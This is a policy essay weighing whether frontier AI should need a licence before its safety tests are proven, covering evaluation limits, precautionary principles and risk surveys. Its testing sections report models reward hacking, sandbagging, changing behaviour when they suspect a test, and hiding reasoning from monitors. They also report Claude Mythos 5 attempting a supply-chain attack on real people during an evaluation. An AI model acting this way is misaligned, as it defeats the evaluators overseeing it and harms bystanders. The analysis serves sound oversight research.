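# Licensing Frontier AI Before Safety Tests Are Proven: The Precautionary Case and Its Critics

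## What a licensing gate is and what AI safety tests can show

A licensing gate is a legal rule that forbids a company from training, using or releasing an AI model until an authority has approved it. Governments already require this kind of approval for new drugs and nuclear reactors. Since 2023, some safety researchers, legislators and AI developers have wanted a licensing gate for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. *Certified Safe* (2024) presents a detailed design for such a regime and collects early endorsements of licensing. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that his company supported licensing requirements with risk assessments before release. Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, also asked senators for a licensing regime, and Senators Blumenthal and Hawley included licensing in a bipartisan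 framework for an AI law.

Supporters argue that a large enough catastrophe can't be undone, so models must be checked beforehand. Critics answer that no existing test can distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, and that without one, a licensing authority would approve and refuse models more or less at random. The strength of this objection depends on what a licensing gate requires tests to show and what the tests available in late 2026 can show.

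### The parts of a gate

A licensing gate can apply at different stages of a model's life. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) distinguishes a license to deploy a model widely from a license to develop it, and gives reasons why a deployment license alone may come too late. Someone can steal or leak a finished model before its release. Developers also test models on crowdworkers and use them internally. Companies may never release some models widely, because they only want to sell what they invent with them.

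A licensing gate needs six parts, wherever it is placed. The law must specify which models it covers, for instance all those above a certain amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model). It must name a decision-maker and set a criterion, which is what the developer must show to get approval. It must also set a deadline for the decision and a default that determines whether the developer may go ahead or must keep waiting if the deadline passes without one. Finally, it must let the developer appeal a bad decision to someone other than the original decision-maker.

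A rule's default, meaning what happens if the regulator misses its deadline, is easy to overlook. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reviews provision by provision. Before releasing a new model, developers would have to submit it for evaluation to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's office for testing AI models. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. CAISI could not block a release in any case, so this is not a licensing gate by the definition above. Khan worries that the rule would bind developers only as far as CAISI could keep up. If CAISI had a veto and developers had to wait for its decision, the same delays would hold up every model in its queue. Khan also found that the blueprint never defines "severe risk", the term its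 evaluation duty depends on, so anyone turning it into a licensing gate would still have to write that criterion.

### Rules that resemble a gate

Registration requires a developer to tell the government about a model, but not to pass a test. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, defends a version in which the developer confidentially discloses the amount of compute and data used to make the model, its parameter count, the tests the company has run and what the company knows about the risks. Hadfield would set the threshold where the government's knowledge ends, which may differ from the level at which models become dangerous.

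Published disclosure makes this kind of information available to everyone. California's SB 53, already in force, includes disclosure duties, and Khan thinks transparency reports are the part of a federal law that Congress could set up soonest, since templates exist. But a developer who both writes the report and chooses the redactions can leave out almost anything. Audits involve an outsider, but under OpenAI's blueprint the auditor would check whether the company followed its own safety framework, which wouldn't show whether the framework was good enough.

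A government could also have the power to recall a model after release. Hadfield's registry would provide this power, because commercial buyers would have to check that a model's registration is valid. If one developer discovered a dangerous capability that its competitors had not looked for, the government could suspend the registrations of similar models and quickly halt their use. Hadfield leaves open how far this should apply to a business that runs a downloaded copy on its own machines. Unlike a licensing gate, a recall power lets a developer release a model without first satisfying the state, and the model stays on the market until the state finds a reason to act.

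In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues compare disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and stress how malleable these categories are. A registry would in effect be a licensing gate if its officials could reject applications.

### What a capability evaluation measures

Under approval regulation, the kind of licensing used for drugs, a regulator decides whether to license a product based on tests that the developer must run first. For frontier AI, the obvious tests to use are capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do something dangerous.

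Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model could break into a company's computers. They build a simulated network, hide a file in it, give the model a command line and a fixed number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and instruct it to fetch the file. The model succeeds in two runs out of ten, and the authority must decide what a score of 20 percent means.

A test is valid if its results predict what the model will do, or enable, in the world. The 20 percent figure could fall short of that in many ways, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes the common ones. The model may have reached the file through a shortcut the evaluators accidentally left open, which is called reward hacking. Its training data may have included the same exercise. It may have refused some runs, or a network fault may have made the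 file unreachable. It may also have underperformed on purpose, which is called sandbagging. These errors can be large. When the independent evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the model at first appeared able to finish tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After human reviewers threw out the successes that came from reward hacking, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

Even a clean score comes from a simulated network, which differs from a real one with defenders in it. The gap between test and reality is wider still for biological weapons. Guha and colleagues discuss an MIT exercise in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour. The chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and explained how to generate them from synthetic DNA. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia, so the exercise could not show how much danger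 the chatbots had added. They were writing about the models of 2023, and today's are far stronger, but they are still right that a valid test would have to measure how much a model helps someone who already has a library and a search engine.

### The state of testing in late 2026

Two of the gravest risks have no equivalent of the simulated network: loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. Khan finds no accepted way to measure either, and no agreed evaluation methods even for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's blueprint leaves CAISI to develop the methods later with the companies it would evaluate.

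In the meantime, developers rely on judgment. Google's safety report on one of its newest models, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), adds "holistic assessments" of loss of control and of automated AI research to its threshold tests. It finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". That may well be right, but without a common scale, another assessor could look at the same evidence and disagree, and a licensing authority would have no neutral way to choose between them.

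Where a measure does exist, it is better at showing that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. A model that fetches the hidden file without cheating can do the task, but one that fails may only have lacked time or tools. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, runs cyber tests much like the one above. OpenAI reports that performance on them improved by up to 59 percent when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and was still rising at the highest budget tested. Results also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and keeps track of its work. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own cyber tests when the harness condensed earlier steps so that the model could keep using them.

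OpenAI advises describing a result of this sort as a lower bound, which is an awkward basis for licensing. A high enough lower bound can justify refusing a license, but approving one requires some assurance about the upper bound, and more testing can only raise the lower bound.

The newest difficulty is that models often raise the possibility in their written reasoning that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of how a model chooses to behave, in 96 percent of cases. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cites another example from the same findings, in which Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

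If a model behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested, the authority learns very little from a pass. It is harder to establish whether this suspicion changes behavior, and the evidence is mixed. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting shortcut, and the model cheated in 34 percent of runs. When the prompt opened with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7 percent. With the same line, the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days and covered a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

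At OpenAI, by contrast, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use (*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose did, and a true description had the opposite effect from a false one. Because the gap between test behavior and real behavior varies in size and direction, an authority could not simply apply a discount to the scores.

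Anthropic's own audits also found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. These signs appeared in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent Claude models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no indication of the direction or size of the change in behavior.

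A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also be mistaken. During an AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that the victims rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning dismisses the setting as unreal. For a licensing authority, a failed alignment test is therefore again much stronger evidence than a passed one.

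Evaluators learn about these suspicions partly by reading what models write while they reason, and models can now do more reasoning without writing it down. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems in AISI's tests without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the paper behind AISI's post, that some of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening faster than they had expected. Developers try to make up for weak tests by combining methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, and explains where each falls short.

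### Safety cases

Some other industries, including nuclear power and aviation, use safety cases rather than lists of test scores. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains how an AI developer might write one. The developer states objectives, argues that the system meets them, supplies evidence and sets out the scope within which the argument holds. The reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe.

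In their illustration, the risk becomes unacceptable when the chance of an event with at least 1,000 deaths reaches one in ten million per year. No test could observe a rate that low, so the argument relies on the model's inability: experts set red lines for dangerous capabilities, evaluations indicate that the model has not crossed them, and therefore the model could not cause such harm even if it tried.

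The conclusion can still be false even if every step of this is sound, because the model may have failed its evaluations by sandbagging or because its budget was too small. Buhl and colleagues address part of the problem by adding a margin for a year of expected improvements in prompting and tools, though the size of that margin is also a forecast. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, from Google DeepMind, makes an inability argument about scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer does not share. It argues that a model very likely could not scheme successfully if it fails tests of stealth and of situational awareness (working out what setting it is in). The situational awareness part of that argument looks hard to sustain for a model that, in 96 percent of cases, considers whether it is being evaluated, though the stealth part might still hold.

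Developers can argue that a model is safe on grounds other than its inability to cause harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues claim by claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment in the company's models is "very unlikely", based partly on experience with earlier models and partly on alignment tests. It lists among its limitations that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe." This format lets a reviewer see which claim rests on which test, but it doesn't make the tests any better. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to give reliable assurance for systems with much more dangerous capabilities.

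AISI still holds that developers cannot guarantee today's systems will always behave as intended. Supporters of a gate see this as a reason to make developers wait. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a Stanford HAI policy brief on the work of Guha and colleagues, supports the opposite conclusion, because licensing needs a dedicated agency and clear criteria or standards for evaluation, which would take months if not years to establish. The open question is whether a state may require approval for a model when it cannot yet check rigorously whether the model is safe.

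## Whether disputed estimates of catastrophe can justify a gate

The precautionary argument for requiring approval before reliable tests exist has four premises. A catastrophe caused by a frontier model may be irreversible. Its probability, though unknown, is not negligible. By the time the danger is proven, it may be too late to prevent the harm. And holding a model back does far less harm than the catastrophe would. Supporters conclude that if all four premises hold, a government should make developers wait.

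*Frontier AI Regulation* made a version of this argument in 2023. Once a frontier model is stolen or openly released, nobody can get the copies back. Capabilities had repeatedly emerged in new models without warning, so dangerous ones could go unnoticed until it was too late to avoid severe harm. Regulation would burden only the handful of companies able to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. The paper called the probability that the next generation of models would have dangerous capabilities "ambiguous", but high enough to justify targeted regulation.

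It did not endorse a gate, though. It left open whether licensing was warranted or feasible at the time and recommended unspecified "preliminary measures". That caution seems right, because the same four premises could support reporting duties, security rules or a power to recall models. The premises are also stronger for some releases than others. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is much harder to reverse than offering a model that runs only on the company's own servers, which the company can switch off.

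### Weak and strong precaution

Versions of the precautionary principle differ greatly in what they would require of a government. In the weakest version, found in the Rio Declaration of 1992, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, calls the weak versions sensible. They remove one argument against a licensing gate, but a legislator would still have to show that the gate was cost-effective.

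The strong version demands much more. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) describes it as putting the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk and requiring the state to regulate even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. A rule that keeps every frontier model off the market until its developer proves it safe would be a fairly pure example.

In a 2006 article, *A Core Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner looked for a position between the two. He started from maximin, a decision rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Following maximin everywhere would be absurd, since people could never cross a street, so Gardiner limited it to situations that meet three conditions he took from John Rawls. The decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what the safest option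 guarantees, and face alternatives with outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner added that the outcomes considered must be realistic. Hopster, a philosopher who applies the principle to climate decisions, finds that scholars who disagree about almost everything else in this field agree on that last requirement. Others doubt that any such rule can work, and *There is no core to precaution* argues against Gardiner that no single formula captures precaution.

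Frontier AI meets some of these conditions better than others. There are no reliable probabilities, as the estimates below show. Human extinction is an unacceptable outcome, but whether it is a realistic one is disputed. The condition about gains fits worst, because people who hope that AI will help to cure their disease care a great deal about what they would lose by playing safe.

Maximin, which compares options only by their worst cases, also favors a ban over a gate. If the tests are imperfect, some dangerous models will pass, so the worst case with a gate is the same catastrophe as without one. Supporters of a gate therefore need a rule under which making the catastrophe less likely counts as a benefit.

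Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) offers two principles that can justify a gate even when estimates of catastrophe are disputed. Under the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who don't know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. Under the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, they should take special precautions against the worst cases, partly because people fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) adds the political argument that officials may delay precautions without good cause when the costs are immediate and the benefits come much later.

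The idea of an option goes back to the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed in 1974 that keeping an irreversible choice open has a value of its own when more information is on the way, even for someone with no special dislike of risk. In an invented example, a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and releasing it brings a gain of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 50 if it isn't. Releasing it today is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it would pass an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If a year's delay cuts the gain from 10 to 9 but researchers will know by then whether the model is dangerous, the developer can wait and release it only if it is safe. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, about twice as much as releasing it now.

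If researchers learn nothing during the year, however, the developer faces the same risk for a smaller benefit. The release is then worth only 3.1, and the delay was wasted. The option to wait also loses most of its value if the developer can release the model, monitor it and withdraw it easily before it does much harm. So anyone who defends licensing on the basis of option value needs to explain what officials will learn during the delay, and why they couldn't learn it after a limited release.

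*Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) distinguishes this loss of flexibility from another meaning of the word, the loss of something unique. Extinction would be irreversible in both senses. Most harms that evaluators test for, such as a large cyberattack, would be irreversible mainly for the people they killed or ruined. The case for precaution therefore depends heavily on which catastrophe people have in mind, and the surveys of its probability differ a lot in which catastrophe they cover.

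### What the estimates measure

The best-known numbers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the group's survey from the fall of 2023. The group wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15 percent. Each respondent received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

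| What respondents estimated | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The last row is odd because extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any means. Different people answered each version, but Grace and colleagues assigned them at random, so the wording probably affected the answers. Wording had a much larger effect elsewhere in the survey. Respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave even odds by 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this gap as an example of why expert surveys need careful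 handling.

Critics have also asked who answers such surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation didn't mention risk and that 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent. This is a good answer to the charge that worried researchers skewed the result by responding in larger numbers, but it doesn't address the effects of wording, which Grace and colleagues themselves count as evidence against the forecasts' accuracy.

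The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more demanding method. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* introduces a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. A later report puts the number of participants at 169. Some were experts on particular risks and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about world events. They earned rewards for accuracy and for persuading one another. According to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12 percent for AI experts and 2.1 percent for superforecasters.

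Months of argument changed few minds. The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed especially strongly. Its paper *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, more than 160 times the skeptics' estimate of 0.12 percent.

Nobody can check these long-range forecasts yet, but the institute could check some of the tournament's short-range ones. On 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. Their similar accuracy removes a common reason for trusting the superforecasters' lower estimates, which is that superforecasters are better at forecasting, though underestimating AI progress doesn't make either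 group wrong about extinction.

The newest forecasts come from the same institute's standing panel, which began in June 2025. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth survey, from May and June 2026, in which experts estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe where more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. Their answers depended on how fast AI progresses up to 2030. In a slow scenario, where AI is only a capable assistant, the median expert put the chance at 0.08 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2100. In a rapid scenario, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the median estimates were 1 percent by 2030 and 10 percent by 2100.

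Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report results in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that are startling by comparison. They questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. For 18 of the 24 risks they rated, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 at 10 percent or more if organizations and governments took no new measures. Their average estimate for dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5 percent.

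Much of the difference comes from how "catastrophic" is defined. Saeri and colleagues included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, a million deaths, or a collapse of democratic norms on a similar scale. The forecasting panel's definition requires over 800 million deaths. When the institute asked the panel how likely AI was to cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median expert said 62 percent and the median superforecaster said 70 percent. People whose estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of 100 can still agree that AI will probably cause a serious disaster. That agreement strengthens the case for some regulation of AI, but societies allow many technologies that cause disasters of that size, usually without making every new version wait for a license.

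A different kind of survey suggests that most researchers worry more about other things. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 4,260 responses from mid-2024 and found that only 3 percent named existential risk as their biggest worry. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation all came up more often. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as having privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. The 3 percent is compatible with the 5 percent from AI Impacts, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about misinformation. The response rate was also low. The reported 7.6 percent counts everyone who opened the survey, and the responses analyzed come to about 4 percent of the people invited.

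Selection matters even more when people volunteer their views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found a mean estimate of 50.5 percent before the talks at a public event at Harvard, on a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several high figures from individual researchers. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

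### Whether such numbers can guide policy

Even low estimates of the risk imply a large expected loss. If the median superforecaster is right that AI has a 0.38 percent chance of killing everyone by 2100, the expected loss among today's 8 billion people is about 30 million lives. Supporters of precaution can therefore argue that the details of the dispute don't matter much.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster could justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways. One is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. Another is to calculate the probability from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they know how the frequency of impacts falls with size, but no comparable theory exists for AI. That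 leaves personal judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record does not justify trusting an unexplained estimate of a remote danger, because a habit of exaggerating such dangers would not show up in anyone's record. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same, except that she never goes below 1 percent, so she gives a one-in-a-million event a chance of one in a hundred. To be 95 percent confident of seeing the first forecaster score better, one would need around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another. Narayanan and Kapoor also think estimates of AI catastrophe probably err upward, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who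 worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

Their central objection is the political one that a government that limits people's freedom must give them a justification, and a number with no method behind it doesn't provide one. They also note that officials read these figures loosely. A chair of the US Federal Trade Commission once presented herself as an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and that help on balance even if the risk is negligible.

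Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of the numbers is largely convincing, but their policy conclusion doesn't follow from it. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say that it is low. A reader commenting on their essay raises the same problem with their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is also a forecast without a reference class. AI Impacts adds that policy decisions are bets on guesses about the future, even when nobody writes the guesses down. A legislature that lets companies release any model they like has also made such a bet. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that those who want to restrict freedom must justify their estimates first. But that is a principle about the burden of proof, and someone could accept everything they say about forecasting and still reject it.

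Deep uncertainty therefore favors neither inaction nor a gate. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, offers a clearer way to describe the disagreement. If you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank, you might use those sides to estimate the probability of rolling a star as one third. But your evidence guarantees only one star among the six sides, so what Lohn calls the Belief is one in six. As many as four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility is four in six. A single probability doesn't show the gap between these two numbers, which represents your ignorance.

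The same applies to AI forecasts. Lohn shows that an expert who gives a 25 percent chance of catastrophe could mean that a quarter of the evidence supports catastrophe and three quarters contradicts it. The expert could also mean that there is hardly any evidence, and that the little there is splits in the same one-to-three ratio. In the latter case, Belief in catastrophe would be 0.1 percent and its Plausibility 99.7 percent.

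Narayanan and Kapoor in effect ask for Belief before a government restricts anyone, and Belief is low. Precautionary arguments rest on Plausibility, which is high for anyone who admits to knowing little. More forecasts of the usual kind won't settle the disagreement, because it is about which quantity should trigger action. Plausibility alone is too weak a trigger, since it is high for any danger that nobody has studied, which is why the threat must also be realistic. Observed behavior provides some evidence that the threat from AI is realistic, including the attack on real people that Claude Mythos 5 attempted during a UK government test, though no such incident has come close to the catastrophes in the surveys.

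None of the surveys included a question about how much a licensing gate would reduce the risk, which is what a legislator would most want to know. Saeri and colleagues came closest by asking experts to assume that "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures were in place. Under that assumption, the experts lowered their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities from 21.5 to about 12 percent. But the researchers deliberately kept the description of these measures brief, so the experts may have imagined different sets of policies, some of which may not have included licensing.

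### The risks of delay

Sunstein's main objection to strong precaution is that every option carries some risk, including doing nothing and regulating strictly, so a principle that forbids any unproven risk forbids every option. In his words, it "leads in no direction at all". This objection does not depend on how likely the harm is. A frontier model that an authority holds back might have helped to find a drug or to repair flaws in hospital software before criminals exploited them. Delay could also let a less careful developer or a rival state take the lead. That could itself be a catastrophe, and it might be hard to reverse, so a strong precautionary principle would forbid the gate as well as the release.

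The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, adds more ordinary objections in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024). It warns that the principle can distort regulators' priorities, justify protectionism and stifle innovation, and recommends regulating specific applications of generative AI case by case instead of imposing general rules. That would work reasonably well for a medical chatbot, where a regulator can see what the product is for. It is less helpful against a model that someone steals or repurposes, because nobody will have submitted the dangerous application for review.

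Defenders of precaution usually reply that a measure must be proportionate. Its burden should fit the harm it might prevent, and the dangers it creates must meet the same standard of realism as those it is meant to avoid. The Rio Declaration partly reflects this idea by referring only to cost-effective measures. A proportionate rule might hold back one model for two months but would not stop AI research for a decade. It could also require less of models that run on a company's servers than of models whose weights anyone can download.

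There is some evidence that delay is useful in itself. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that optimists and pessimists on its panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves society less time to adapt. But they were judging the pace of AI as a whole, and holding back one company's model slows the field only if the gate also covers its competitors or they choose to wait.

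Proportionality answers the charge of paralysis, but applying it again requires the disputed estimates. To call a two-month delay proportionate, an official has to weigh the drawbacks of waiting against some reduction in risk, which requires at least a rough idea of the probabilities. The size of that reduction also depends on the quality of the tests.

### A gate with imperfect tests

A simple calculation shows how these two things interact. It is only an illustration, and every number in it is invented. Suppose that a model about to be released is dangerous with probability *p*, and that releasing a dangerous model causes a loss *L*. Blocking a safe model costs *C* in lost benefits. A gate blocks a share *s* of the dangerous models and a share *f* of the safe ones. Compared with having no gate, its value per model is

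*p·s·L − (1 − p)·f·C*

The first part is the expected loss the gate prevents, and the second is the expected benefit it destroys. A full ban blocks everything, so both *s* and *f* equal 1. Suppose *L* is 1000, *C* is 5, and a fairly good gate catches 80 percent of dangerous models while blocking 10 percent of safe ones.

| Policy | Value if *p* = 1% | Value if *p* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | 0 |
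| Full ban | 5.05 | −4.0 |
| Gate with *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1 | 7.5 | 0.3 |
| Gate that tosses a coin | 2.5 | −2.0 |

If the risk is 1 percent, a ban is better than nothing because it prevents an expected loss of 10 and causes a loss of 4.95. The gate is better still because it keeps most of that protection and lets 90 percent of safe models through. At 0.1 percent, the ban does more harm than good, but the gate remains slightly worthwhile. Two people whose risk estimates differ tenfold could therefore both support this gate, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor ask of a policy. The gate would still do more harm than good if the risk were negligible.

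The coin toss represents the critics' complaint that approvals and refusals would be arbitrary. A gate that can't tell dangerous models from safe ones blocks the same share of each, so *s* equals *f*, and the formula reduces to

*s·[p·L − (1 − p)·C]*

The part in brackets is the value of a full ban, so a random gate is worth that value multiplied by the share of models it blocks. The best policy is therefore to block every model if a ban would do good and none if it would do harm. If the benefits and harms of a ban balance exactly, every policy is worth zero. A random gate never beats both a full ban and no ban, so the critics are right on this narrow point whatever the probability of catastrophe.

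Tests only have to be better than chance to escape this result. With the losses above, the gate that catches 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly blocks 10 percent of safe ones is the best of the three policies when *p* is between about 0.06 and 2.2 percent. Below that range, having no gate is better, and above it, a ban is better. With much weaker tests, which catch half of the dangerous models and block 40 percent of the safe ones, the range shrinks to between about 0.4 and 0.6 percent. Supporters of such a gate would have to know the probability of danger quite precisely, and the surveys show that nobody does. Better tests therefore make a gate easier to defend to people who disagree about the risk.

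Since a failed capability evaluation is stronger evidence than a passed one, suppose instead that a gate catches only a fifth of dangerous models but blocks only 2 percent of safe ones. This gate is worth 1.9 at a probability of 1 percent and 0.1 at a probability of 0.1 percent. It would be a useful filter against the most obvious dangers, but four out of five dangerous models would still get through with the government's approval.

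None of the survey figures can directly replace *p*, because they give the chance of a catastrophe over decades from all AI systems together, whereas *p* is the chance that one particular model is dangerous. Someone who expects a 5 percent chance of extinction this century might put *p* for the next model far below 1 percent, or might expect *p* to jump once models pass a certain level of capability. The values of *s* and *f* are no better known. To measure them, evaluators would need models they already knew to be dangerous or safe.

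The calculation also assumes that nobody would respond to the gate. Developers might train their models to pass the tests, which would lower *s*, or invest more in safety to get approval, which would lower *p*. They might also move abroad. If a competitor soon releases an equally dangerous model where the gate doesn't apply, blocking the first one prevents much less than *L*. And since many refusals would only delay a model's release, *C* may be lower than if they blocked it permanently.

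Review can also produce evidence that improves later decisions, as happened with some older licensing systems, but the formula doesn't count this benefit. It also leaves out the cost of running the authority. At a probability of 0.1 percent, even the fairly good gate is worth only 0.3 per model, so modest costs for staff, computing power and waiting time could cancel the gain.

The calculation's most difficult omission is a loss too large to quantify. If *L* rises from a thousand to a million, a ban is worth about 5 even when the chance that a model is dangerous is only one in 100,000. Some people put the loss from extinction higher still, because it would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely it is that he exists. Without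 some limit on *L*, a ban scores higher than any gate that might let a dangerous model through, almost regardless of how good the gate's tests are.

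## Who should carry the burden of proof

Since nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is or how good the tests are, an authority will often have to decide on inconclusive evidence. Debates about who should carry the "burden of proof" tend to merge three questions: who must produce the evidence, how strong it must be (which lawyers call the standard of proof), and who loses if it is inconclusive.

### One model and one inconclusive test

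Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model helps novices with a laboratory procedure that makers of biological weapons need. They recruit 40 volunteers without scientific training. All of them get a search engine, and half also get the model. Three of the 20 without the model complete the procedure, compared with six of the 20 with it, so the model appears to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points. Suppose the law counts a model as dangerous if it raises the rate by 20 points or more.

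With so few volunteers, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −10 to +40 points. A rough calculation gives a 65 percent chance that it is below the legal limit. Whether the developer may release the model then depends on who carries the burden of proof.

| Rule | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Developer must show that the model is probably safe | Release |
| Developer must show with 95 percent confidence that it is safe | No release |
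| Authority must show that the model is probably dangerous | Release |
| Authority must show with 95 percent confidence that it is dangerous | Release |
| Authority must show more than a 5 percent chance that it is dangerous | No release |

A rule that licenses an AI system only if there is at least 95 percent confidence that it is safe is equivalent to a rule that refuses a license if the chance of danger is above 5 percent. Requiring developers to carry the burden of proof therefore means little until someone specifies how much proof is enough.

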